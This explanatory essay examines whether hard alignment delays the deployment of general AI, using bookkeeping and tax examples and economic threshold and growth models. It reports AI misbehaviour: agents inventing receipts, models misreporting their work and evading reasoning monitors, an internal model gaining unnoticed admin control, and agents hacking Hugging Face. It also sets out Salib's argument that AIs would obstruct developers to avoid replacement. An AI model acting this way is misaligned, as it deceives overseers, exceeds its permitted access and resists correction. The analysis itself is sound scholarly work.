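# Would hard alignment delay the arrival of deployable general AI?

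## What the claim says, and which arrival date it concerns

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system tries to do what its developers and users intend. Most discussion of it concerns safety, because a powerful system with the wrong aims could do great harm. Alignment also affects whether a system is worth paying for. If alignment is hard, AI systems may be unreliable, and so sell badly or stay in the laboratory. General AI would then come into use later than it would if alignment were easy.

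Suppose a small company is considering giving its monthly accounts to an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The agent reads the bank statements, posts the invoices and closes the month in an hour. Occasionally it can't find the receipt for a payment and makes one up so that the ledger balances. In this example, with invented figures, a human bookkeeper charges $2,000 a month and the agent costs $200. If an accountant can catch most of the false receipts for $600, and the rest cost the company $500 in an average month, the company still saves $700 a month and should probably buy the agent. If the accountant can catch them only by redoing the books for $2,000, the company loses $200 a month and should not buy it.

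Real agents make errors that a company would have to catch. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 160 bookkeeping tasks set in ten fictional companies. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average. Each model attempted each task eight times. None got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right on all eight attempts, although one got 21.5% fully right at least once. In one failure, Claude Fable 5 mistook a programme director's report for a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by keeping tasks on which three frontier models had scored low. On an easier 101-task test from the accounting-software vendor DualEntry, *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 80.2%, so an accountant would still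 have much to check.

Benchek and colleagues attribute most of the failures they examined to bad reasoning, which is not misalignment. An agent that misreads a lease lacks a skill, while one that can tell a receipt is missing and supplies a false one anyway is misaligned. The company sees a false entry in both cases, but only the second is relevant to the claim that hard alignment delays general AI.

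Capable systems with known alignment faults are already on sale. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra to developers at $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $40 per million of output, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes it for work in law, sales, finance and accounting. Outlook Business' *GPT-6 Astra Explained* reports that OpenAI sold the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, for tasks that included tax preparation, while warning that it was more likely to disguise the steps it took to solve a problem. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newer model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

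### Terms

*Capability* is what a system can do on a task at full effort. It can be well ahead of alignment. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that seemed to have a lot of medical knowledge. Users had trouble drawing on that knowledge, partly because OpenAI had trained the model to predict text rather than to help users.

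The *intrinsic difficulty of alignment* is how much work alignment takes, regardless of the time or money available. For example, a proof that takes mathematicians twenty years is equally hard whether they have ten years or fifty.

*Usefulness* is the value a user gets from a system after subtracting the cost of its errors and of checking its work. In the example above, it was $700 a month after also subtracting what the company paid for the agent. *Controllability* is how far people can direct, correct and stop a system, including in situations where they did not test it. An agent could keep excellent books for two years and then continue paying a supplier after the manager has told it to stop. It would have been useful for those two years without being fully controllable.

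The *deployment threshold* is the lowest reliability at which an actor finds it worthwhile to use or release a system. It varies with the actor and the job. For example, a firm may accept a rough draft of a memo from an agent that it would not trust with payroll. *Deployable general AI* is AI that can do most intellectual work and that someone is willing to put to real use. *Internal deployment* is a developer's use of its own model for real work, including AI research, before or without public release.

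An *alignment tax* is the capability, money or time lost by making a system aligned. *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and its popularity to Paul Christiano, both alignment researchers. In *Distinguishing Three Alignment Taxes*, Jan Leike, also an alignment researcher, divides the tax into lost performance, the expense of the work (researchers' time, computing, payment for human feedback), and the time it takes to turn a pretrained model, which has had only its first and largest round of training, into one aligned enough to release. The third is the kind of delay at issue here, though it may last only a few months. The tax is negative where alignment makes a system more useful. For example, alignment would have made GPT-3 more useful to anyone asking it a medical question.

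*Reward hacking* is a form of misalignment in which an AI scores well on a task by exploiting how it is graded instead of doing what was meant. If a developer grades a bookkeeping agent on whether the ledger balances, the agent may learn to invent receipts, which an auditor can find. *Deceptive alignment*, another form, is behaving as intended while watched or tested in order to pursue other goals later. A deceptively aligned bookkeeping agent would keep honest books through a trial month to get access to the company's bank account, so an auditor would find nothing wrong in that month's books.

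### How hard alignment would lead to a later date

The delay depends on a chain of causes, and a break anywhere in it is enough to remove the delay.

1. Alignment is hard. Developers do what they know how to do, and their systems still aim at something other than what people intended.
2. The systems misbehave. A wrong aim has to show up in conduct, and it need not: an agent that cares only about balanced ledgers does honest work in every month when all the receipts are there.
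3. Somebody notices. This depends on how good the checks are, and the checks may be getting worse. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz quotes it, records more signs than in GPT-6 Astra that the model can tell when it is under test, and greater skill in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.
4. The developer earns less, or holds the system back. Customers may cancel, regulators may step in, or the developer may stop of its own accord, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026, when it paused much of its model development for two weeks after its agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*.
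5. General AI reaches deployment later. The lost money or time has to matter. A developer that loses its accounting customers may still sell to programmers, and a rival may release a comparable system on the original date.

Crude failures get furthest along this chain. Everyone would notice an agent that invents a receipt every week, and nobody would buy it. But a crude failure also gives its developer a clear fault to work on and a commercial reason to fix it, so the delay may be short. Subtle failures may be far harder to remove, but they are also the most likely to break the chain at the third step, because people won't wait for a fix to a problem they haven't noticed.

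### A strong version and a weak one

The strong version of the claim is that nobody will deploy general AI until somebody has solved alignment. Leopold Aschenbrenner comes close to it in *Want to Win the AGI Race? Solve Alignment* (2023), an essay addressed to people who want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) quickly. He argues that the ability to align such a system "could well be" the binding constraint on deploying it, because boards, governments and the public will not accept a system that might go badly wrong. He says the solution has to be clear enough for a consensus that it works, so a working method that experts still disputed would not be enough to allow deployment. He also concedes that society's response might turn out to be "totally ineffectual".

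The weak version is only that hard alignment causes some delay. Carlsmith supplies its premise by describing some amount of alignment as a significant constraint on AI's usefulness and commercial viability. He does not accept the strong version, because he expects systems that look good enough to deploy to be much easier to build than systems that are really aligned, and he expects some developers to deploy the former.

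A little notation shows how far apart the two versions are. Let C be the year in which systems become capable enough, A the year in which alignment is solved to the satisfaction of those who decide, and D the year of deployment. On the strong version

D = max(C, A),

so that deployment waits for whichever comes later. If C is 2030 and A is 2040, the delay is ten years. If A is 2028, there is no delay at all, however hard the work was, because it was finished before anyone needed it. On the weak version

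D = C + d,

where d is a delay that grows with the difficulty of alignment and could be six weeks or six years. Evidence that d is above zero supports the weak version and says very little about the strong one.

The claim is worth arguing about only if it covers general AI of any kind, including systems that developers release without solving alignment. If it covered only *aligned* general AI, it would be true almost by definition, because harder alignment work takes longer.

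### Built, used inside, sold

"Arrival" can mean that a developer has built a system, has begun using it for its own real work, or has started selling it to customers. These dates can be far apart, and forecasts often concern only the earliest. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, for instance, measures timelines by when systems can fully substitute for a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. A system could meet that test on the day its training ends, before any customer can buy it.

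GPT-6 Astra passed through these stages in 2026, whether or not it counts as general AI. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that during internal testing, an experimental version gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, and that staff did not notice at once. In early September, OpenAI released the model to selected enterprises and planned to extend access to developers and paying ChatGPT users within days. Use by the developer's own staff can be just as real as use by customers. For example, OpenAI reports that many of its employees have made GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper counterpart to GPT-6.2 Astra, their default model.

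Misalignment affects each date differently. It is most likely to delay the date of sale, since customers, regulators and newspapers can all push that back. Internal use is less likely to be delayed, because the developer has no customers to lose, has experts at hand to check the output, and may gain a great deal if the model speeds up research. Misalignment can still delay internal use, though, because a model working inside the company is close to the company's own systems and could do harm there, as the Astra episode shows. The date of building should move least. It slips if lost sales shrink the training budget, the developer halts training runs, or reward hacking spoils the training itself, so that the model learns to fool its graders instead of learning the skill.

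So the claim can be true for one date and false for another. Suppose a developer finishes a general system in 2029, starts using it for AI research that month, and judges it too unreliable to sell until 2032. Misalignment has delayed the sale by three years without delaying development. If the system is good at research, its successor may even arrive early. That possibility is no longer remote. According to the report that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in the company's safety rules.

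Carlsmith defines deployment as the point where a system leaves the testing environment for a position of real-world influence, even if it exerts that influence only through people who follow its instructions. This includes internal deployment and what he calls unintentional deployment, in which a system breaks out of its test environment before anyone has decided to release it. In that second case, misalignment brings real-world influence forward instead of delaying it.

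### The sign of the relationship

The claim predicts that the harder alignment is, the later deployable general AI tends to arrive. This is a comparison across ways the world might turn out, since there is only one actual history. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* instead puts alignment difficulty and timelines on separate axes of a chart, so that any degree of difficulty can go with any date. If the claim is right, and the timeline means the date of deployment, the combination of very hard alignment and very early general AI should be unlikely.

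People easily confuse this with the reverse effect, in which the arrival date affects whether alignment succeeds. If general AI comes early, researchers have less time to finish the alignment work and are more likely to fail. This effect underlies the same analysis's expectation that timelines of twenty years or more would leave plenty of time for a better scientific understanding of alignment.

Suppose alignment takes fifteen years of work from today. The problem will still be unsolved if capable systems arrive in five years, but solved if they arrive in twenty. The intrinsic difficulty is fifteen years in both cases, so the arrival date of capable systems affects only whether the work is done in time. Now suppose capable systems are five years away, but alignment takes thirty years instead of fifteen. On the strong version of the claim, the added difficulty delays deployment from year fifteen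 to year thirty.

Both effects can operate at once, but they look contradictory when "hard" is used loosely. If "hard" means "unlikely to be solved in time", early arrival goes with hard alignment, but if it means "requiring a lot of work" and the claim is right, early arrival goes with easy alignment.

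## The argument that a misaligned system would not be worth using

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made an early version of the argument in a 2020 post about GPT-3. GPT-3 was more likely to answer a sum correctly if the user first gave it two or three other sums with their answers. That is too few examples to teach arithmetic, so GPT-3 could presumably add already, and the examples only made clear what the user was asking for.

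Wentworth saw this as the prototypical alignment problem, because the difficulty was turning what a person wants into something the system will act on. GPT-3 predicted what a human writer would put next, so a good prompt was text that a human writer would probably have followed with what the user wanted. He used "capability" to mean how closely the model's continuations matched real human writing. No prompt could get GPT-3 to do long addition, and he counted that as a lack of capability because a better text predictor would be able to do it.

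He expected capability to be the main limit in the near term, because GPT-3 had little working memory and a limited understanding of the world, though a careful prompt might already get usable advertising copy or editing from it. He expected alignment to become the limit later, because developers had a clear way to raise capability by continuing to train larger models, while hardly anyone was working on how to specify what users wanted.

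Suppose an office has 100 kinds of task, and its staff know how to ask a model for 30 of them in a way that works (the figures are invented). The number the office gets done is roughly the smaller of that 30 and the number the model can do. If the model can do 20, the office gets 20 done, and a more capable model would help. If the model can do 90, the office gets 30 done, and a model that could do all 100 would add nothing.

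Wentworth predicted that people would put much more effort into prompts, because better ones would now make money, although he expected most of the early methods to be barely good enough. He also predicted that alignment would become a much harder bottleneck once models passed human ability. For example, a user might ask for the design of a cheap fusion generator. People who claim to have one are mostly cranks, so a model that faithfully imitates human writing would probably produce a crank's design, even if it had learned enough physics to do better. The user might get round this by listing real inventions with a description of each and leaving fusion as the last heading, but the model might then produce science fiction.

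The fusion example depends on a model that only imitates. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, became better than the best human players because a computer can check who has won a game and reward moves that no human would have thought of. OpenAI also moved beyond pure imitation with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it trained on human feedback. Wentworth's bottleneck should therefore matter more in work that is hard to grade, such as a ten-year corporate strategy, than in work like programming, where a test can show whether the code runs. The bottleneck might delay AI in only some of the jobs that people expect general AI to do.

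### Permission to deploy

In a 2023 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that a developer may be unable to get approval to release a model even if it does excellent work. This is a different obstacle from the one Wentworth describes, where the user can't get good work out of the model. Aschenbrenner asks whether anyone would allow a system with, say, a 10% chance of destroying humanity, and compares it to a drug with a similar risk under review by the US Food and Drug Administration.

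He bases his forecast of the public response to general AI on covid. In February 2020, he recalls, society hardly seemed to be paying attention, and a few weeks later the United States was in lockdown. He expects an intense, clumsy and possibly overcautious reaction, with pressure from newspapers, employees, boards and national-security officials. He thinks the constraint could apply even without fear of extinction, because a developer would struggle to deploy a future model across the economy if it couldn't make sure the model obeyed the law.

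He also gives a technical reason to expect the constraint to tighten. The alignment methods of 2023 relied on people to judge a model's output, but nobody can judge 100,000 lines of code too complicated to follow. Those methods would therefore fail as models became superhuman, and it might stay unclear until very late whether a system was safe.

Unclear safety delays deployment only if the developer has to prove that its system is safe. Drug companies have to prove this before they can sell a drug, but software companies generally don't, so critics have to show that the product is dangerous. The covid comparison has a similar weakness. Governments could count the patients in hospital, but when a misaligned system behaves well, there is nothing equivalent to count. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore most convincing for a system that has already caused an obvious accident, and less convincing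 for internal deployment, where the developer's employees may be the only people who know enough to object.

### Understanding what people want

Steven Pinker, a psychologist, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, had earlier argued that understanding what people want is part of intelligence. In a well-known story, a factory owner tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it strips the planet for metal. If Pinker and Mitchell are right, an AI that misunderstood its owner so badly would not be intelligent enough to do that. *Is GPT-3 the death of the paperclip maximizer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, took the progress behind GPT-3 as a strong sign that developers could avoid such disasters without much difficulty, defining them as cases where a powerful AI pursues a goal without a good model of human psychology, intent and ethics.

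Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) gives a smaller example of a machine that lacks this understanding. Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, said that in San Francisco she had often got stuck behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind. A car that does this can't yet drive well, so its makers have to fix the fault to have a good product. If all misalignment were like this, harder alignment would delay general AI.

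The usual reply is that a system can know what people want and still not do it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes this point about superhuman systems, which would act on whatever they optimise for. Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, and people have understood this since Darwin without making it their highest goal. Salib suggests that hardly anyone would agree to stop minding starvation in return for descendants who were 20% more fertile. Likewise, a bookkeeping agent may supply a false receipt even though it can explain exactly why the client wouldn't want one.

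*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* argues that this reply covers only part of the original problem. The post accepts that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre of alignment research, always expected extra difficulty in getting an AI to care about human values. But it argues that they also emphasized how hard it would be to identify those values. If GPT-4 understands human values well, identifying them may have been easier than they feared.

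A commenter on Wentworth's post doubted that the remaining part is especially hard. The commenter's reasoning was that a network that can tell other animals apart can learn to recognise koalas with some further training, so perhaps developers can pick out "human values" in a trained model the same way. Wentworth replied that "human values" is a more abstract concept than "koala", and that a proxy is easily mistaken for it. For example, a model might learn to predict what a committee of moral philosophers would endorse, but the committee may be wrong.

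A deceptively aligned system that understands its users perfectly and, for now, does everything they ask gives them full value, so Wentworth's bottleneck wouldn't delay it. Aschenbrenner would expect a delay if enough experts suspected the deception. Pinker and Mitchell's argument gives no reason for a delay, because the system lacks no understanding. GPT-3, by contrast, could add but didn't always do so when asked. By Wentworth's argument, this failure would make it less valuable to users. The boards and governments in Aschenbrenner's argument would have little to fear from it, and Pinker and Mitchell could attribute it to limited intelligence.

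### Lost sales

Hard alignment could delay general AI in at least three ways: buyers get less for their money, developers can't trust the research that AI systems produce, and AI systems decline to build successors they can't align.

Lost sales cause a delay only if misalignment costs buyers enough to change what they pay, and if the developer can't fix it cheaply. Both conditions could plausibly hold when a system is misaligned with a particular task. In the comments on his post, Wentworth separated task alignment from alignment with human values, which he thought a very powerful system would need. An accounting firm wants accurate books and has little reason to pay extra for an agent that would also behave well if it ran a country. If task alignment is easy and alignment with human values is hard, then alignment as a whole is hard, but sales may hardly suffer. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking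 by Artificial Intelligence* accordingly holds that developers can deploy impressive systems in the real world without solving alignment, and Carlsmith also expects useful systems to arrive before aligned ones.

Buyers can also tolerate much misunderstanding when another attempt is cheap. Wentworth and the commenter argued about a hypothetical AI that writes software from a written description. Wentworth pointed out that human programmers do badly when they work from a single specification without feedback. The commenter answered that this matters because programmers are slow and expensive. If the AI costs almost nothing to run, the customer can look at the result, change the description and try again. If each attempt costs $1 to run and $2 to inspect, and one attempt in four is right, a right result costs $12 on average, which is still very cheap for a piece of software.

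More attempts only help customers who can recognise a right result, so they won't help a company that can't tell an invented receipt from a real one. Lost sales should therefore matter most for faults that are expensive to catch but that buyers eventually notice. How much such faults reduce investment in AI depends on the size of the losses and on competition, which the next section examines using a growth model.

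The argument also depends on when alignment methods fail. Wentworth compared simple alignment methods to a wooden truss, a bridge design that works over short spans but is certain to fail at some greater length that nobody has yet worked out. He admitted that he had not always distinguished methods that work on weak AI from methods that keep working as AI grows stronger. If today's methods work until general AI arrives and fail only on more capable systems, developers can sell general AI on time.

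### Research that developers cannot trust

AI systems that do AI research could bring general AI forward. They bring it forward less if researchers have to spend a long time checking their work. Suppose a project takes a human researcher h days, an AI does it in m days, and a person then needs k days to check the result. The speed-up is

h / (m + k).

If a task takes a human ten days (h = 10) and the AI one day (m = 1), research goes five times as fast when checking the AI's work takes one day, and twice as fast when checking takes four. With ten years of research left at the human pace, general AI would be two years away in the first case and five in the second. If misalignment were the only reason for the extra checking, it would have delayed general AI by three years. In practice, researchers also have to check for honest mistakes, which a perfectly aligned AI would still make.

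This delay has a limit. Once checking takes nine days, the AI saves no time, and researchers can go back to doing the work themselves. General AI would then arrive when it would have without any help from AI. It would arrive later than that only if false results misled the researchers or a misbehaving system did damage.

This argument holds only if checking an AI's work takes a lot of effort, and for much capability research it doesn't. If an AI claims to have found a way to train models twice as fast, researchers can train a model that way and time it. An AI may cheat on a benchmark, but researchers can test the new model on questions that the AI has never seen. Alignment research is harder to check. If an AI reports that a new model has no hidden goals, researchers have no simple score that would confirm it.

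One response is to use fairly advanced systems that seem safe in practice to find better ways of aligning their successors. Carlsmith warns that these systems may not find an adequate method, and that the more capable ones the developer builds next may not either, until the developer reaches the limit of what it can keep safe.

Untrustworthy research may slow alignment work more than capability work. That would delay general AI if deployment has to wait for alignment, as in the strong version of the claim. Otherwise, general AI would arrive nearly on time, with alignment further behind than if the research had been trustworthy.

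### AI systems that decline to build successors

Many writers on AI risk assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, gives the usual reason, that greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Salib, a law professor, disagrees, arguing that a more capable AI endangers the AI that built it for the same reasons it endangers people. He writes of AI systems fearing and wanting things, but says readers can take this as a metaphor for how the systems would act.

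In his example, an AI that makes paperclips trains a more capable successor on the same reward it was trained on. The old AI came to value bending metal because bending earned it reward, but the successor finds that casting metal earns more and comes to value that instead. The successor makes more paperclips, but the old AI sees it as a stronger rival that uses up metal for the wrong purpose. The old AI also cannot simply copy its goal into the successor, because the goal is spread across billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and neither people nor the AI can read it from them.

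Salib supports this with an experiment in which an AI collected keys in a virtual world and was rewarded only for using them to open chests. In training there were always more chests than keys, so every key was worth having. In a new setting with twice as many keys as chests, the AI still gathered all the keys before it opened the last chest. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) shows theoretically that an agent that doesn't always choose the best action can lose its alignment exponentially as it modifies itself, while limited knowledge alone does not cause this.

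An AI would hold back for this reason only if it saw the risk and did not know how to align a successor. Salib therefore considers the order in which three abilities might appear.

| Order of appearance | What the AI does | Danger to people, on Salib's first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Improving itself, seeing the risk, aligning a successor | Improves for a while, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improving itself, aligning a successor, seeing the risk | Improves without a pause | High |
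| Seeing the risk, improving itself, aligning a successor | Waits until it has solved alignment | Low |
| Seeing the risk, aligning a successor, improving itself | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Aligning a successor, seeing the risk, improving itself | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Aligning a successor, improving itself, seeing the risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

He expects easier abilities to come earlier. Most people can understand the danger of a hostile AI, and he notes that millions have seen it explained in the film *Terminator 2*. Few people can improve on the best existing systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He concludes that an AI will probably understand this danger first, then become able to improve itself, and only later learn to align a successor. Progress should then level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

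The argument holds only if AI systems have no safe way to improve, would lose by taking a risk, and can refuse effectively. Each of these conditions is doubtful. An AI could improve by running on faster chips or making copies of itself. Salib replies that the copies might compete with one another, and that better hardware might require a chip factory, which people would probably notice. Readers of an early version suggested copies that exist only for a single task. Such copies would have little time to compete, and might give an AI enough extra labour to work on alignment.

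Refusing to build a successor can also be the riskier choice for an AI. Salib notes that developers tend to stop running old models once they have better ones, and he treats this as a motive for AI systems to obstruct their developers. It is also a motive for them to build a successor that might not share their goals. If an AI expects its developer to replace it next year with a model that has unrelated goals, a successor with a 30% chance of sharing its goals looks attractive.

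Developers decide what their models work on. Salib concedes that people might push AI past the human level without help from self-improving systems, but he suggests that AI systems could stop them by corrupting data or planting bugs in code. That would be serious misalignment, and it would leave developers with research they couldn't trust.

Even if Salib is right on every point, the effect on the date of general AI is small. The AI that declines to build a successor is already about as capable as a person, so general AI has more or less arrived by then. Its refusal would delay the superhuman system that comes next.

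### Whether the claim is true by definition

The commenter on Wentworth's post also objected that people were in danger of using "the alignment problem" to mean any gap between the present system and the ideal one. The commenter imagined a program that represents each word as a list of numbers and sorts the words into things people like and things they dislike. If the program did badly, some people would call this a failure of alignment, even if longer lists would fix it.

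A definition of misalignment this loose would cover an agent that misread a lease or invented a receipt. The claim that hard alignment delays general AI would then be empty, because it would mean only that good AI takes a long time to build if it is hard to build.

Wentworth answered that a failure does not count as misalignment if a better general predictor would avoid it. By that test, the word-sorting program lacks capability, while GPT-3 had an alignment problem with simple sums. The test works well for models that only predict text, but developers now also train models on graded tasks, which can improve skill and conduct together, so it needs a broader form. An AI is misaligned on a task if it can do the task under some conditions, such as a different prompt or a little retraining, but doesn't do it when a user plainly asks. For example, an agent is misaligned if it reports missing receipts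 when told that an auditor will check every entry, but invents receipts at other times.

Misalignment is still hard to distinguish from a missing skill. Enough retraining may teach an AI an ability instead of drawing out one it already had, and an AI that hid an ability well enough would seem not to have it. Some people call InstructGPT better aligned than GPT-3, while others call it merely more capable. The test also excludes Pinker and Mitchell's argument from the claim, because a system that can't grasp what people want lacks a capability.

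The remaining claim is that, of two systems with the same abilities, the one that less reliably tries to do what its users intend will go into real use later, because it costs more to check or because someone refuses to release it. The delay will be longer if the fault is harder to remove. This claim could prove false if buyers pay as much for either system, if developers release both on the same schedule, or if developers can fix the faults within weeks once they start losing money.

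## How error costs and competition set the point of deployment

Lost sales can delay general AI only if a system is too unreliable for anyone to gain by using it. How reliable it has to be depends on how much harm a failure does and who bears it, so two firms can set very different deployment thresholds for the same system.

### The threshold for a single task

Take an accounting practice that is thinking of letting an AI agent prepare and file its clients' tax returns. Let B be what the practice gains from a correct return, L what it loses on a wrong one, C the cost of running the agent, and p the probability that a return is correct. The practice loses L whether a wrong return comes from misalignment or from a lack of skill. On average it makes

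pB − (1 − p)L − C

on each return, which is more than zero when

p > (L + C) / (B + L).

As an illustration, if a correct return is worth $100, a wrong one costs $1,000 in penalties and the agent costs $5 to run, the agent must get 1,005/1,100 of returns right, or about 91%, to break even. An agent that gets 90% right would lose the practice an average of $15 per return. Cheaper computing would hardly help, because the threshold would still be about 91% if the agent cost nothing to run.

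If the practice's contract makes the client pay nine-tenths of any penalty, L falls to $100 and the threshold to 105/200, or about 0.53. With an agent that is right 60% of the time, the practice then makes an average of $15 a return while its clients lose an average of $360. The clients' loss is an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who decides. It makes deployment profitable for the practice long before it is worthwhile overall. This would not last if the clients noticed and left, and a later section covers what real customers have done.

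The practice could instead bear the whole loss and pay an accountant $30 to check each return. If the accountant catches every wrong return before the agent files it, a failure costs only the $35 already spent. The threshold then falls to 35/100, or 0.35, so an agent can be worth using even if it gets most returns wrong.

Paying the accountant $30 to check is worthwhile only while the average penalty avoided, (1 − p)L, exceeds $30. The practice should therefore stop checking once p exceeds 1 − 30/L, which is 0.97 if the practice bears the whole loss and 0.70 if it bears a tenth.

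| Share of returns the agent gets right | Practice bears the whole loss | Practice bears a tenth of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | Does not use the agent | Does not use the agent |
| 0.35 to 0.70 | Uses it and checks every return | Uses it and checks every return |
| 0.70 to 0.97 | Uses it and checks every return | Uses it without checking |
| Above 0.97 | Uses it without checking | Uses it without checking |

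Poor alignment can therefore change how firms deploy AI without stopping them from deploying it. In both columns, firms use an agent that is right 80% of the time. In the first column, misalignment delays the day when the accountant can stop checking the agent's work.

That kind of delay lasts longer when reliability improves more slowly. Suppose the agent fails on 40% of returns today and developers halve the failure rate every year. A practice that bears the whole loss and has no reviewer will wait about 2.2 years to reach its threshold of 0.91. If alignment is harder and each halving takes two years, it will wait about 4.4 years. A practice that has a reviewer, or that bears only a tenth of the loss, can start today in both cases, so the harder alignment problem doesn't delay it.

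The threshold of 0.35 generously assumes that the accountant catches every wrong return. If the accountant catches nine in ten, the threshold rises to about 0.68, and if the accountant catches only half, it rises to about 0.89, nearly as high as with no review. Faults that are hard to see should therefore delay deployment more than obvious ones, provided the practice knows how many it is missing. If it believes that the accountant catches everything, it will start at 0.35 and lose money.

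### Tasks that stay with people

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, examine the same question for a whole economy. They ask whether AI that can replace human labour would make world output grow by more than 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate, and treat hard alignment as one of nine possible obstacles. Firms might find misaligned systems unprofitable to deploy at scale, people might have to check every fact in work where accuracy matters, or developers might deliberately build AI that leaves most decisions to people. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that all of these have roughly the same economic effect, because each leaves some fraction f of tasks unautomated.

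How much this matters depends on how easily the economy can make do with more of one task's output and less of another's. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. If σ is 1/3, a 10% rise in the relative price of one task's output reduces its relative use by only about 3%. The model uses a related number,

ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

which is −2 when σ is 1/3. A negative ρ means that tasks depend on one another, so that a shortage in one holds back the rest, as a lack of drivers holds back a delivery firm with a full warehouse.

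Before automation, the economy spreads its labour and other inputs evenly over all tasks. AI then takes over a share 1 − f of them and does them so cheaply that they no longer limit output. The original inputs move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets 1/f times as much as before. Total output rises by a factor of

f^((1−ρ)/ρ).

Even if misalignment left people doing a quarter of all tasks (f = 25%), output would be eight times as high as before with ρ = −2, because the exponent is 3/(−2), or −1.5, and 0.25^(−1.5) is 8. With the same ρ, the factor is 32 if people keep 10% of tasks and 89 if they keep 5%.

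The factor of eight rests on two values that Erdil and Besiroglu consider unfavourable to growth. They cite estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States that run from 0.45 to 0.87, all above 1/3. Whether an eightfold rise counts as explosive depends on how long it takes. It works out to about 30% a year over eight years and about 7% a year over thirty. They judge it "unlikely", which they define as a probability of 10% to 33%, that alignment difficulties would block explosive growth.

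This is evidence against the strong claim that nobody will deploy general AI until someone solves alignment. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because f is an assumption of the model, not a prediction. Erdil and Besiroglu say it is unclear which values of f hard alignment implies. If misalignment left half of all tasks to people, output would rise by a factor of only 2.8, and if every task needed a trustworthy system, output would not rise at all. Their question is also separate from timing, since hard alignment could postpone the boom by ten years without preventing it.

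Erdil and Besiroglu would take the obstacle more seriously if the elasticity turned out to be lower than they expect, which would make the tasks left to people a tighter bottleneck, or if there were evidence that early alignment failures make capable systems unprofitable for private firms. Many writers assume that a misaligned AI would do what people want until it became powerful, but Erdil and Besiroglu don't think the evidence is strong enough to take this for granted. If capable systems instead failed early and expensively, each firm would slow down out of self-interest, without a negotiated agreement.

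In the model, developers also have a reason to keep working on the tasks that misalignment holds up, because automating the last of them removes the last bottlenecks. When ρ is −2, cutting f from 25% to 10% quadruples output. The money at stake therefore grows as fewer untrusted tasks remain. That should shorten the delay if money can solve the alignment problem, but it also makes it more tempting to automate those tasks with systems that nobody has shown to be trustworthy.

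### Deploying without checking

A fraction f that stays with people represents firms that don't automate work when they can't trust a system. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that many firms will automate anyway. In their account, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because it depends on experts' time and on how long the consequences take to show. The set of tasks that AI can do but people cannot afford to check should therefore grow.

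Catalini and colleagues suggest that this difference in cost explains which products sold first. Chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code produce results a person can check in seconds. In longer and riskier work, they expect competition to push firms towards deploying without verification, because the firm keeps the savings while much of the harm falls on others or comes to light years later. They call this a "Trojan Horse" externality because the output looks right on every measure anyone tracks but isn't what people intended.

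In the tax example, suppose a proper check costs $150 instead of $30. That is more than a correct return is worth, so no practice will pay for it. A practice that bears the whole loss from an error then waits until the agent is right 91% of the time, whereas one that bears a tenth of the loss starts at 53% and checks nothing. Expensive verification therefore delays deployment in the first practice and leads to unsafe use in the second, only because they bear different shares of the loss. This is why Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that return the cost to the firm. Such rules would also raise the accuracy at which firms deploy, making the weak version of the claim more likely to hold.

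Catalini and colleagues' theory does not measure how much unverified work firms will accept, and insurers or large customers could refuse such work without any new law. Firms could also try to cut the cost of checking by having one AI check another, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may miss the same errors. In that case the firm would overestimate how reliable its AI reviewer is and deploy too early.

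### What rivals add

So far a firm that waits loses nothing. If a rival would take its customers in the meantime, waiting has a cost, W, and the firm should deploy when its expected result is better than −W. The threshold becomes

p > (L + C − W) / (B + L).

If waiting costs the practice $200 for every return it leaves to a competitor, its threshold falls from 0.91 to 805/1,100, or about 0.73. Just above that threshold, the practice still loses money by using the agent, but less than it would lose by waiting.

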